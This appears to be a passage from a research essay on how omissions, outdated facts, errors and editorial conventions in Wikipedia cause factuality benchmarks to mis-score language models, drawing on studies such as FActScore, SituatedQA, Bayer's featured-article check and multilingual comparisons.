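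Semnani and colleagues later found, without giving a number, that editors had resolved many of the tagged contradictions. WikiContradict therefore reflects Wikipedia as it stood in early 2024.

### Support from cited sources

Two articles can agree with each other even if neither is well sourced. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked 1,485 articles about people, including those that Min and colleagues had used for FActScore. Their dataset, PeopleProfiles, has about 49,000 claims from the articles' introductions (leads) and 98,500 from the rest of the text (the body).

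Walden and colleagues checked the lead and the body differently because Wikipedia's guidelines treat them differently. The lead summarises the article and often has no citations, so the body should support its claims. Claims in the body should be supported by the sources they cite. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini split the text into claims, selected up to three sentences as evidence for or against each one, and scored the claim from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). The researchers counted a claim as unsupported if it scored 0 or less.

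| Claims | Checked against | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| In the lead | The body of the same article | 19.3% |
| In the body | Cited sources that anyone can read online | 26.5% |

Lead claims are even harder to trace to an outside source. The researchers could not trace 82% of them, because the body sentences that supported those claims had no citations.

An unsupported claim can still be true, so these results do not mean that a quarter of Wikipedia's biographies are false. In the lead, many of the unsupported claims are dates and places of birth or death that appear nowhere else in the article, which breaks a guideline. A citation in the lead would not have counted as support, because the researchers checked these claims only against the body.

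For body claims, the main problem is that Walden and colleagues left out printed books and paywalled articles, which many biographies cite extensively. For example, a sentence might cite both a free online newspaper obituary and a printed biography. If only the biography mentions the subject's first job, that claim counts as unsupported even if an editor copied it accurately from a good book. Editors also often give one citation for a whole paragraph, so the source for a claim may be attached to a different sentence.

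The grading was also strict. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to use common knowledge, so a claim that Ottawa is in Ontario would score 0 unless that was in the source. The right score was not always clear, either. When three of the researchers scored 160 claims themselves, their agreement was 54.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. It rose to 64.6 when they included the model's scores. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but many labels are still debatable.

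The true level of support could also be lower than these figures. Walden and colleagues checked only body sentences that had citations, and they suspect support would be weaker across all sentences that should have a citation. Some supported claims will also be false, because newspapers and websites make mistakes.

Wikipedia's body text would have a factual precision of only 73.5% under FActScore's formula, with Wikipedia's free online sources as the knowledge source.

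### Errors in featured articles

Checking whether a statement is false is slow, so Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits to Wikipedia since 2003, used a language model to suggest where to look. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had written that GPT-5 found an error on almost every Wikipedia page he read. Bayer tested this claim on featured articles, the roughly 0.1% of articles that have earned Wikipedia's highest rating after a review of their accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style.

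Each day for 31 days in October and November 2025, Bayer gave ChatGPT a link to that day's featured article from Wikipedia's main page and asked it to find at least one error. He then checked every alleged error against the sources.

| Bayer's verdict | Alleged errors |
|---|---|
| Valid, and he corrected it | 35 |
| Valid, but he had not corrected it | 3 |
| Not an error | 13 |
| Inconclusive | 4 |
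| True, but not a mistake in the article | 1 |
| **Total** | **56** |

The 38 valid errors make up 68% of the total and came from 28 of the 31 articles (90%). In one inconclusive case, the article repeated a probable mistake about the actor Chris Pratt from a source that Wikipedia considers reliable.

Even if 90% of articles contain at least one error, the error rate per fact can be very low. If an article contains 300 facts and errors occur independently, an error rate of 0.8% per fact gives it about a 90% chance of having at least one error. Bayer's test cannot show the actual rate per fact because he did not count the facts or look for every error. The prompt asked for at least one error, and ChatGPT usually stopped after one or two.

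Many of the errors were small and easy to explain. In an article on a snooker tournament, an editor had misread "foul shots" as "four snookers" a week before the article reached the main page. Another article converted five miles to ten kilometres because of a confusing setting in the conversion tool. Other errors had lasted much longer. The article on the Gunpowder Plot had confused the sheriff of Worcestershire with the sheriff of Worcester for almost 16 years. For nearly 13 years, the infobox on the American politician John Bullock Clark had given the wrong end date for his term, although the article's text had the right one.

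At least eight of the valid errors were in infoboxes, which are separate from the text and easy to overlook when someone updates it. A system that searches the 2018 corpus of Karpukhin and colleagues would not retrieve such errors, because that corpus excludes infoboxes.

A person had to check ChatGPT's suggestions because some were wrong. In several cases it misread the page's layout and reported words or numbers as missing when they were visible on the page. It also rejected a date in the article on the siege of Tunis because the ancient historian Polybius does not give one, although a modern book cited in the article does. Bayer suggests that ChatGPT could not read the book and relied too heavily on Polybius, whose text is online. Automated checks of this kind tend to favour sources that are free to read, as the check by Walden and colleagues did.

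The weakest part of the experiment is that Bayer alone decided which errors were valid. He describes three of them as somewhat nitpicky, and each was the only valid error in its article. Without them, the result would be 25 of 31 articles, or 81%. Another editor, Wehwalt, disputed one of the three. The article on the British fourpenny coin had said that the coin and the silver threepence "could not co-exist" because they were the same size. ChatGPT flagged this as an error because both had circulated for ten years, and Bayer agreed. Wehwalt replied that the phrase meant only that the arrangement could not last, and that Bayer's correction had introduced a doubt not in the source.

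Other editors objected to the headline because Bayer had tested 31 of more than 6,800 featured articles. The sample size is less of a problem than they thought, since even 31 articles give a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 97%. A better objection is that the sample was not random. Editors look for variety when choosing articles for the main page, and the articles they choose received their featured rating more recently than featured articles in general. It is also unclear how the result applies to ordinary articles, which have had less review but are often shorter, with fewer places for an error.

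Bayer did not give ChatGPT the same task with another encyclopedia, so his experiment does not show whether one would do better. In the best-known comparison, from 2005, the journal *Nature* asked specialists to look for errors in science articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Britannica publicly rejected the method and the conclusions, and *Nature* stood by them. They disagreed partly over what should count as an error, as in the argument about the fourpenny coin. Editors have had two decades to rewrite the Wikipedia articles, so the comparison is poor evidence about the snapshots that benchmarks use. It also covered only science, whereas many benchmark questions are about people, places and films.

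### Text written by language models

Since late 2022, some of the new text in Wikipedia has been written by language models, the same kind of system that benchmarks use Wikipedia to test. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia, ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on all 3,078 new articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. None of the flagged articles dated from before the launch of ChatGPT, and the flagged share rose each term afterwards.

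The share appears to be higher among new pages in general. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, the volunteer editor Ellia Lebleu says that Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on the English Wikipedia as machine-written in late 2025, and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu, who helped to found a project that removes such text, considers these figures a lower bound, because Pangram flagged nothing when tested on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT. That test shows that Pangram rarely flags human writing, but it doesn't measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses, so Lebleu cannot tell whether the later drop reflects fewer machine-written pages or models that are harder to detect.

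These percentages describe submissions rather than the encyclopedia that readers see. Many drafts never become articles, and new pages are a small part of a site with more than seven million articles. The figures also leave out text that editors add to existing articles, and they don't measure accuracy, since a flagged article may be correct. According to Lebleu, models now rarely invent references, but it is "extremely commonplace" for the cited source not to support the text. This is an experienced editor's impression, not a count, of the fault that Walden and colleagues tried to measure.

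On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. The previous guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) quotes one editor describing a change in mood from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

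Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate whole articles. These rules would probably still allow Bayer's method, because he used ChatGPT to find errors and wrote the corrections himself. Other language editions set their own rules. German-language editors had already voted for a comprehensive ban by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

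A model's mistake could become part of a benchmark's answer key. Suppose a newcomer asks a chatbot for a biography and pastes it into Wikipedia with a wrong birth year. If nobody notices, the next snapshot will include the error, and any model that has learned the same wrong year will be marked correct. The 2018 and 2019 snapshots predate ChatGPT, and FActScore's copy from April 2023 can contain only a few months of chatbot text. The June 2026 snapshot that Xiong and Zhang use could contain more than three years of it. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing an older copy, but will then mark some up-to-date answers wrong.

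## When is a true answer marked wrong?

A grader may mark a true answer wrong because Wikipedia omits the fact, is out of date or contains a mistake. Even when Wikipedia is right, the grader may not recognise the model's answer as another way of saying the same thing.

### Facts that Wikipedia omits

FActScore counts a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia does not mention it. To check how often this happens, Min and colleagues drew 30 unsupported facts at random from ChatGPT's biographies of people in the two most obscure groups and searched the whole web for each one. They found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, published a memoir called *Cut*, which they found on Google Books.

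Three out of 30 is 10%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. ChatGPT scored 16% on the most obscure people. If a tenth of its other claims about them were true, its real accuracy would be about 24%, with a range of 18% to 38% across the confidence interval. At 24%, Wikipedia would support about two-thirds of ChatGPT's true claims about these people (16 out of 24). This rough estimate is much less reassuring than "only 10%" sounds, and it is easier to reconcile with the larger comparison in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where Wikipedia articles supported two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. Some of the 27 facts that Min and colleagues could not confirm may also be true, since many facts about obscure people are not online.

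The problem can be far worse outside English. Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and hired native speakers to check them. For 32 people per language, some famous and some obscure, the annotators labeled each claim twice, once using one Wikipedia page in that language and once using the whole internet. The last column below, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, gives Wikipedia's coverage, which is the share of true claims that it supports. A claim counts as true if the annotators found support for it on the internet.

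| Biographies | Internet supports | Wikipedia page supports | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 97.3% | 88.4% | 90% |
| Spanish, Gemini | 82.9% | 75.3% | 91% |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 90% |
| Arabic, Gemini | 69.2% | 60.9% | 87% |
| Bengali, GPT-4 | 97.5% | 61.2% | 62% |
| Bengali, Gemini | 82.0% | 57.8% | 69% |

In Bengali, GPT-4 scored 36 points lower when annotators checked facts against Wikipedia than when they used the internet. Limiting annotators to one Wikipedia page could account for part of the gap, but in a larger set of biographies, letting annotators use all of the Bengali Wikipedia raised the two models' scores by only about two points. Some of the web pages may also be wrong, so the 97.5% GPT-4 scored with the internet is probably a little generous. Neither problem comes close to explaining the 36-point gap. Even for people known mainly in Bengali-speaking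 regions, annotators labeled facts more accurately with the English Wikipedia than with the Bengali one.

Wikipedia also omits whole subjects. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected names from a million conversations between users and chatbots. They kept about 7,900 unambiguous ones, from the Vietnam War to a driving school, and gathered web pages about each. For 52% of the names, those pages did not include a Wikipedia article. The true share without an article may be lower, because the researchers took only the first ten search results for each name and discarded any they could not use. It may also be higher, because they dropped names with no usable pages, which would rarely have had an article. The figure counts each name once, regardless of how often users mentioned it, so it does not measure the share of users' questions that fall outside Wikipedia.

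Benchmark builders, including Min and colleagues, usually leave out subjects without a Wikipedia article, so a missing article need not lower a model's score. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues graded models' descriptions against web pages and gave a point only if every fact had support. All eight models did worse on names without a Wikipedia article, though part of the difference may be because declining to answer also scored zero. Still, a test limited to subjects in Wikipedia probably overstates how well models describe the things people ask about, even though it penalises some true claims about the subjects it includes.

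### Answers that have changed

A true answer can be marked wrong when a benchmark's gold answer is out of date. In 2005, the player with the most three-point shots in National Basketball Association history was Reggie Miller, and in 2014 it was Ray Allen. Stephen Curry passed Allen in December 2021, so a benchmark whose gold answer is still "Ray Allen" will penalise a model that correctly answers "Stephen Curry".

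In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) studied questions whose answers depend on when or where they are asked. They estimated that such questions make up about 16.5% of NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions in which systems receive no article. For questions that depend on time, crowdworkers used Wikipedia to record the current answer, the previous one and the dates of the change. Many of the previous answers had lasted only about a year.

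In one experiment, Zhang and Choi used 476 questions with answers that were current in February 2021. For 209 of these (44%), the answer had changed since 2018, about when Google's researchers collected Natural Questions. If the same share applied to all the questions that depend on time or place, about 7% of NQ-Open's gold answers would have been out of date by early 2021. This rough estimate may be high, because Zhang and Choi deliberately included more questions with answers in tables, and those questions often depend on time. More answers will have changed in the five years since.

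An outdated key also marks outdated answers as correct. Zhang and Choi tested the search system of Karpukhin and colleagues, which had been trained on the original gold answers. Even when it could search the February 2021 Wikipedia, it correctly answered only 11.5% of the questions whose answers had changed, compared with 26.6% of the others. Further training on newer answers raised the 11.5% to 17.2%. Many of the system's errors were probably formerly correct answers that the original key would have accepted.

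The right answer can also depend on place. The last year in which states were created is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. Zhang and Choi made questions like this by deleting the place name from existing ones, so their results don't show how often users leave it out. The system they tested was right 23.8% of the time when the missing place was the United States and 2.9% of the time for places that appeared rarely in the dataset, a bias that would be hidden if the answer key had only the American answer.

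Later benchmarks such as SimpleQA have tried to avoid questions whose answers change, but the problem returns whenever researchers pair an old answer key with a new corpus. Outdated references also affect the scoring of long texts. If a model writes that Robert Prevost became Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, FActScore's default Wikipedia snapshot from 2023 cannot support the claim.

### Mistakes in Wikipedia

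If a dataset builder had copied Lúcio Costa's wrong age, 29, from Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer, a model that correctly answered 34 would be marked wrong. If the builder had used Costa's own article, the gold answer would be right, but a search for contradictions would still have flagged it. So the 4.0% of AmbigQA's gold answers that are contradicted somewhere in Wikipedia are not all wrong.

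If the gold answer were false in half the contradictions, about 2% of AmbigQA's answers would be wrong. The real share could be lower, since a question about Costa is more likely to come from his own article than from a passing mention in someone else's, and editors have more reason to check his age there. It could also be higher, because both sides of a contradiction can be false and some errors contradict nothing else in Wikipedia. Correcting the gold answers requires a source outside Wikipedia. Deleting every contradicted question would also remove questions whose gold answers are correct.

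Errors in Wikipedia seem to cause few false penalties in long texts. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI. Only one, about the director of *Kick*, involved an error in Wikipedia, which PerplexityAI had repeated. So no true claim in the sample was penalized because Wikipedia was wrong, but with only 30 claims the real rate could be as high as about one in ten.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

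Natural Questions includes a question about what Beijing was previously called, and the gold answer is "Peking". "Jicheng", an older name for the city, is also correct, but an exact-match grader rejects it because it isn't a listed answer.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often true answers are marked wrong. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open's test set and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a gold answer, and they could search the web for evidence. A third person decided the 13.6% of answers on which they disagreed. The table shows half of the systems.

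| System | Exact match | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT answered from memory, while the other systems searched Wikipedia. Adding 64 example questions with short answers to its prompt raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its accuracy under human judgment by only 4.4 points. Most of the exact-match gain therefore came from learning the expected format.

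More than half of the correct answers that exact match rejected meant the same as a gold answer. For example, a system might give B. R. Ambedkar's full name, or write a sentence about Michael Jordan's return to the NBA in 1995 when the gold answer was just the year. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a video game's release date, where the gold answer was "8 September 2010" and exact match would reject "September 8, 2010".

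The human figures reflect more than differences in wording, because the annotators could search the web and accept answers that were newer than the key. They added these answers to the key without removing any, so a wrong gold answer would still count as right. Some of their decisions are also debatable. Kamalloo and colleagues count Jack Nicholson as a wrong answer to the question of who won the best actor Oscar "in 1975", because he received it in 1976. But he won it for a film released in 1975, and many people would give his name.

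In 2023, language models were not yet a reliable replacement for exact match. Kamalloo and colleagues used them to grade answers that InstructGPT gave with no examples. Of the 86 answers that people judged wrong, InstructGPT accepted 30 as correct and GPT-4 accepted nine. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found that GPT-3.5 also often rejected correct answers. Graders have improved since, and Wei and colleagues disagreed with theirs on only two of 300 answers. For short answers, correct responses marked wrong because of their wording are now mainly a problem in older results and in training methods such as Search-R1 that still use exact match to assign rewards.

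Grading the claims in a long text is harder. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested several checkers on about 3,000 of the claims that people had labeled for FActScore. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, agreed with the human labels 83.1% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed 84.3%. MiniCheck sometimes rejected claims that Wikipedia supports, especially vague claims and those that take some reasoning to verify.

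A checker can also reduce false penalties by using information from outside the Wikipedia page it is supposed to rely on. Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases in which GPT-4 and the native speakers disagreed about a fact. In 100 of them, GPT-4's label did not follow from the Wikipedia page but was correct according to other sources, apparently because GPT-4 had relied on its own memory. These labels are errors by FActScore's definition, even though they make the score more accurate.

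### How the errors change a score

A simple formula combines these causes. Let *t* be the share of a model's claims that are true, *s* the share of its true claims that Wikipedia supports, and *e* the share of its false claims that Wikipedia supports. If the grader makes no mistakes, the measured score is

*F* = *t*·*s* + (1 − *t*)·*e*

The first term counts true claims that earn a point, and the second counts false claims that earn one. If *s* and *e* are defined as the shares that the grader accepts, the formula includes the grader's mistakes and also works for short answers.

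Suppose two hypothetical models each make 1,000 claims. Model A has *t* = 0.92, *s* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.50, while model B has *t* = 0.96, *s* = 0.88 and *e* = 0.05.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 920 | 960 |
| True claims with support | 902 | 845 |
| False claims | 80 | 40 |
| False claims with support | 40 | 2 |
| **Measured score** | **94.2%** | **84.7%** |

Model B makes half as many false claims as model A but scores almost ten points lower. It loses 115 points for true claims that Wikipedia does not support, while model A loses only 18.

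The value of *e* for model A is extreme, since it means that Wikipedia supports half of the model's false claims. In the study by Vu and colleagues, the calculation used for coverage puts *e* between about 1% and 20%, and the higher values are based on very few false claims. But model A would still lead, by 90.6% to 84.7%, if *e* were 0.05 for both models. Accurate models make few false claims, so *e* has little effect on their scores and most of the difference comes from *s*. With *e* at 0.05 for both, model B would overtake model A only if Wikipedia supported more than about 94% of model B's true claims.

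### Why better models are affected more

When a model makes many false claims, most of the claims that a grader rejects really are false. As the model improves, it makes fewer false claims, but the gaps in the key remain. True claims then make up a growing share of the rejections:

*t*(1 − *s*) / [*t*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*)]

The table shows this share for three levels of accuracy, with *s* fixed at 0.95 and *e* at 0.05.

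| True claims | Measured score | Share of rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |

In the first row, the measured score is one point below the true accuracy, because the true claims marked wrong and the false claims marked right nearly cancel out. In the last row, it is almost five points too low. A perfectly accurate model would score 95%, so researchers who tried to raise its score would be trying to remove true statements.

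The Spanish biographies in the study by Vu and colleagues show the same effect. Wikipedia's coverage was almost the same for both models, at 90% and 91%. But about 81% of the GPT-4 claims that annotators rejected had support on the internet and so were not errors, compared with about 32% of the rejected Gemini claims. GPT-4's share was higher because it had made far fewer false claims.

Flaws in an answer key mattered less when the best systems answered 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly. If 3% of the gold answers are wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimate for SimpleQA, the difference between 38% and 43% is still informative, but the difference between 96% and 98% may mean nothing, because a model can gain those two points by giving the wrong answers in the key.

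### Do the errors leave rankings intact?

A common defence of Wikipedia-based scores is that a flawed answer key lowers every model's score by the same amount, so the best model still ranks first. The ranking does hold if *s* and *e* are the same for all models and Wikipedia supports true claims more often than false ones. The formula then becomes *F* = *e* + *t*(*s* − *e*), so a more accurate model always scores higher, though the gaps between models shrink.

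The value of *s* differed among the systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested. Exact match accepted between 69% and 78% of the correct answers from the ten systems that searched Wikipedia, 45% of those from InstructGPT with examples, and 18% of those from InstructGPT without examples. These two versions of InstructGPT ranked eleventh and twelfth by exact match but first and joint fourth by human judgment. Kendall's tau between the exact-match and human rankings was only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated.

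The defence is much stronger when the systems are alike. For the ten search systems alone, Kendall's tau recalculated from the published scores is about 0.66. All ten answered in a similar style and used the same encyclopedia, so exact match lowered their scores by similar amounts. Exact match was much less useful for comparing them with a new kind of system.

Gaps in Wikipedia can also lower some models' scores more than others. In the study by Vu and colleagues, using Wikipedia instead of the internet lowered each model's score by seven to nine points in Spanish and Arabic, so the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini barely changed. In Bengali, it lowered GPT-4's score by 36 points and Gemini's by 24, which cut GPT-4's lead from 15.5 points to 3.4. The ranking itself changed in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where FactGRPO beat its base model only when the source was Wikipedia.

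A large lead over a similar model is therefore fairly strong evidence of greater accuracy. A lead of one or two points is much weaker evidence because a small difference in *s* could produce it, especially if the models were trained on different sources or answer in different styles.

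## When does a score reward agreement with Wikipedia's editors?

A score rewards agreement with Wikipedia's editors when the answer key depends on an editorial judgment, which is a choice about what to include, which sources to trust, or how to word or weigh a claim. Gravity makes rain fall regardless of what editors decide, but they have had to decide whether an album received "modest" or "positive" reviews, which nationality to give an architect, and whether a physicist had done enough to deserve an article. On questions like these, a model gets the point only if it makes the same choice as the editors, even when another choice is equally defensible.

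### Who gets an article

In May 2018, a Wikipedia editor turned down a draft article about the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland because its references did not show that she met the standard for inclusion. On 2 October she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work from the 1980s, and an article about her appeared that day. Questions based on that article could appear in a benchmark built from the December 2018 snapshot, which many search agents still use, but not in one built from a September 2018 snapshot.

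Leaving someone out of a benchmark does not mark any answer wrong, but it changes what the score measures. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) summarises research that found Wikipedia's geographic coverage extremely uneven and strongly biased towards the United States and Western Europe. Wikidata, which supplied the people for FActScore and the questions for PopQA, is also uneven. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) cites an estimate that 11 languages account for half of its content.

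Gender gaps are harder to interpret. *Filling in the Blanks?* found differences between the Wikidata records of male and female members of the European Parliament. These differences were mostly associated with the members' countries of citizenship, so the researchers did not treat them as a sign of gender bias. But nearly all politicians at that level have records, so the result has little bearing on people like Strickland, who had trouble getting an entry at all.

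Benchmark builders can correct part of this. FActScore sampled the people in its test evenly across world regions, but this did not balance the length or detail of the articles about them.

### Which sources count

In October 2025, Wikipedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had placed him second on its 2014 list of the "Sexiest Men Alive". When Bayer asked ChatGPT to look for errors, it flagged this claim, saying that *People* names one winner a year, Chris Hemsworth in 2014, and does not rank the others. Bayer read the magazine's articles that he could find online and thought ChatGPT was probably right. But the Wikipedia article cited a HuffPost report that clearly supported the ranking, which he considered a generally reliable source that contained an error. He recorded the case as inconclusive, and under Wikipedia's rules the sentence could stay.

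Suppose one model repeats Pratt's ranking and gets a point, while another writes that *People* never gave him a number, which is probably true, and loses a point. A short-answer test could produce the same result. If a dataset builder had asked what place Pratt took on the list and recorded "second" as the answer, a model that pointed out the false premise would be marked wrong.

Editors were free to remove the sentence, even though it had a source, if they agreed that it did not improve the article. Replacing it with the correct statement would be harder, because *People* is unlikely to have published an article saying that it did not rank Pratt, and inferring this from old issues would be original research. Negative facts are often hard to source, so when a model corrects a popular mistake, Wikipedia may not support the correction even after editors have removed the mistake.

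The usual checks on an answer key would probably miss the error too. Comparing the sentence with its cited source would confirm the sentence, and searching the rest of Wikipedia would reveal a contradiction only if another article discussed how *People* chooses its winners.

Editors also keep a list of outlets whose reliability they have often discussed, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". According to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), the list has 880 web domains, and editors do not enforce it strictly. The list mostly keeps bad information out of Wikipedia, but it can make a model lose a point for a true claim when the only outlet to report it has a poor record. Such cases are presumably rare but difficult to count, because nobody else has confirmed the story.

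### How much weight a claim gets

Until Bayer's test, the article on the band Neutral Milk Hotel said that its first album had "received modest reviews". ChatGPT said that reviews had been positive and that the album had come 35th in a 1996 critics' poll. Bayer accepted this and changed the article. Anyone grading the claim "the album received good reviews" against the article would therefore have had more reason to accept it at the end of October 2025 than at the start, although the reviews themselves had not changed.

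An editor's wording can also last for years. In 2008, an anonymous editor wrote that Angela Lansbury had "assumed ownership" of the television series *Murder, She Wrote* through her family's production company. Bayer thinks the editor meant something like creative control, but most readers would think she owned the series, which actually belongs to Universal. Bayer corrected the sentence in October 2025, so the 2018, 2019 and 2023 snapshots that benchmarks use presumably contain the old version. A grader using one of those snapshots could accept the claim that Lansbury owned the series, but a grader using a 2026 snapshot should not.

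These two changes fixed careless wording, but on an open scientific question, an article can also change because the literature does. In February 2020, a group of scientists writing in *The Lancet* condemned suggestions that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin as conspiracy theories. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Many virologists still favour a natural origin. Editors have to give each published view space in proportion to its prominence, so an article that followed this rule at both dates would read differently. A claim such as "scientists have rejected the idea of a laboratory leak" could be supported in a 2020 snapshot and unsupported in one from 2025, even though nobody has settled where the virus came from.

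Wikipedia's political slant has also changed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found bias in many articles on US politics that shifted in size and direction over time. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites early evidence of a modest left-leaning slant that later weakened. Researchers who choose a snapshot therefore choose the state of these arguments at that time as well as a set of facts.

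### Which label an article uses

Gerhard Fischer patented a metal detector in 1931. One of PerplexityAI's biographies in the FActScore study called him an inventor, and two annotators disagreed over whether Wikipedia supported this. An annotator could have accepted the claim because his article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", or rejected it because Wikipedia states that Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector in 1881. Min and colleagues write that Fischer commercialised the device but did not invent it.

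The annotators could accept the same patent and dates and still disagree about what "inventor" means. In ordinary usage, a person who patents a new design for an existing device is an inventor, and the claim did not say that Fischer was the first. The article's title is weak evidence either way, because editors add a word in brackets mainly to distinguish people with the same name. If they had chosen "engineer" instead, the claim would have been harder to support, even though the facts about Fischer would have been the same.

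Nationality raises a similar problem. One claim in the study was that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Wikipedia introduces him as "a Canadian architect", so Min and colleagues count the claim as not supported. Three of their automatic checkers accepted it, which they attribute to a tendency to guess nationality from names. That is a good explanation, but the passage does not show that the claim is false, because a person can be both Nigerian and Canadian. Wikipedia's style guide generally recommends opening a biography with the country where the person was a citizen or resident when they became notable, and leaving out earlier nationalities unless relevant to their fame. Editors who follow this advice will often write only "Canadian" about someone who also has another nationality.

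Min and colleagues tried a version of their checker that turned each claim into a question and compared the answers. When the question was about Oboh's job, the expected answer was "architect" and the answer returned was "vice president". Both were correct, but the checker rejected the claim because the words differed. This method did worse than asking "True or False?", and they did not adopt it.

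In a ChatGPT biography of average length, one label is worth roughly three points of the score. A single disagreement with Wikipedia over a label therefore matters little, but nearly every biography gives a nationality and an occupation, so the same disagreement can recur. A model that consistently gives the country of birth as the nationality, for example, would lose points for every emigrant in the sample, while a model that had learned Wikipedia's convention would not.

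Bayer's test turned up other labels that depend on convention:

| Subject | Label in Wikipedia | Alternative | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford | In Manchester, according to the introduction | In Trafford, according to the infobox | The ground is in Greater Manchester but outside the city's boundary |
| A German honour awarded to the archaeologist Georg Karo | Knight Commander's Cross | Grand Cross of Merit with Star | The first is the German government's English name and the second a literal translation |
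| Whitney Spinks's role in the video game *Terraria* | Producer | Executive producer | Wikipedia's instructions for game infoboxes exclude executive producers |

The last row is the most awkward for a grader. If Spinks was an executive producer, editors who followed the instructions would have to remove her name from the infobox rather than correct her title. A grader could then find no support in the infobox for a model's accurate statement of her role.

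### The same person in another language

Researchers who grade against Wikipedia must also choose a language edition, and each edition has its own editors. Smaller editions support fewer true claims, as Vu and colleagues' Bengali results showed. Large editions also differ from one another, partly because their editors choose different facts to include.

Samir and colleagues (2024), in *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages*, built InfoGap, a tool that finds facts present in one language edition of Wikipedia and missing from another. They used it to study how the English, Russian and French editions portray LGBT people across 2,700 biography pages. The editions differed widely in which facts they covered, and the Russian one was more likely to highlight facts with negative connotations.

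Selective coverage like this would affect scores on a metric such as FActScore even if every sentence in the articles were true. A model that emphasized scandals would tend to score better against the Russian articles, and one that listed prizes would do better against an edition that recorded them.

Editors' choices about what to include can also introduce errors. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) compares articles on the English novelist Hugh Walpole, on whom Somerset Maugham based an unflattering character. The English article distinguishes the character from Walpole, while the Russian one implies that Maugham's criticism applied directly to him. The Russian article also omits many of Walpole's achievements and two biographies that portray him favourably. A grader using it could accept a claim about Maugham's opinion of Walpole that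 the English article does not support. Across the whole sample, Russian articles about LGBT people were more negative than comparable Russian articles. The study did not find this pattern in English, and the Spanish results were mixed.

A claim that appears in only one language edition of Wikipedia does not necessarily belong in the others. According to *WikiGap* (2025), which builds on InfoGap, the French article on Peking duck says the dish became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century, and the English article does not mention this. Cixi was born in 1835, so the date must be wrong. Combining the editions into one larger answer key would raise coverage but also add mistakes like this one.

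Editors of some Wikipedia editions have fought for longer over history. The Signpost's *Wikipedia-grounded chatbot "outperforms all baselines" on factual accuracy* (2023) reviews a study of the Japanese Wikipedia that was prompted by reports that editors had rewritten articles on the Second World War to reflect far-right views. Of the 20 most controversial history articles, 11 were largely about Japanese war crimes and right-wing ideology. Editors who took part in edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes, tended to work on several of these articles.

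The study measured conflict, not the articles' final content. The reviewer points out that edit wars may mean mainstream editors are successfully pushing back, while a faction may already control a quiet edition, and gives the Croatian Wikipedia as a comparison. A benchmark builder who avoided contested articles might therefore still include articles that a faction controls.

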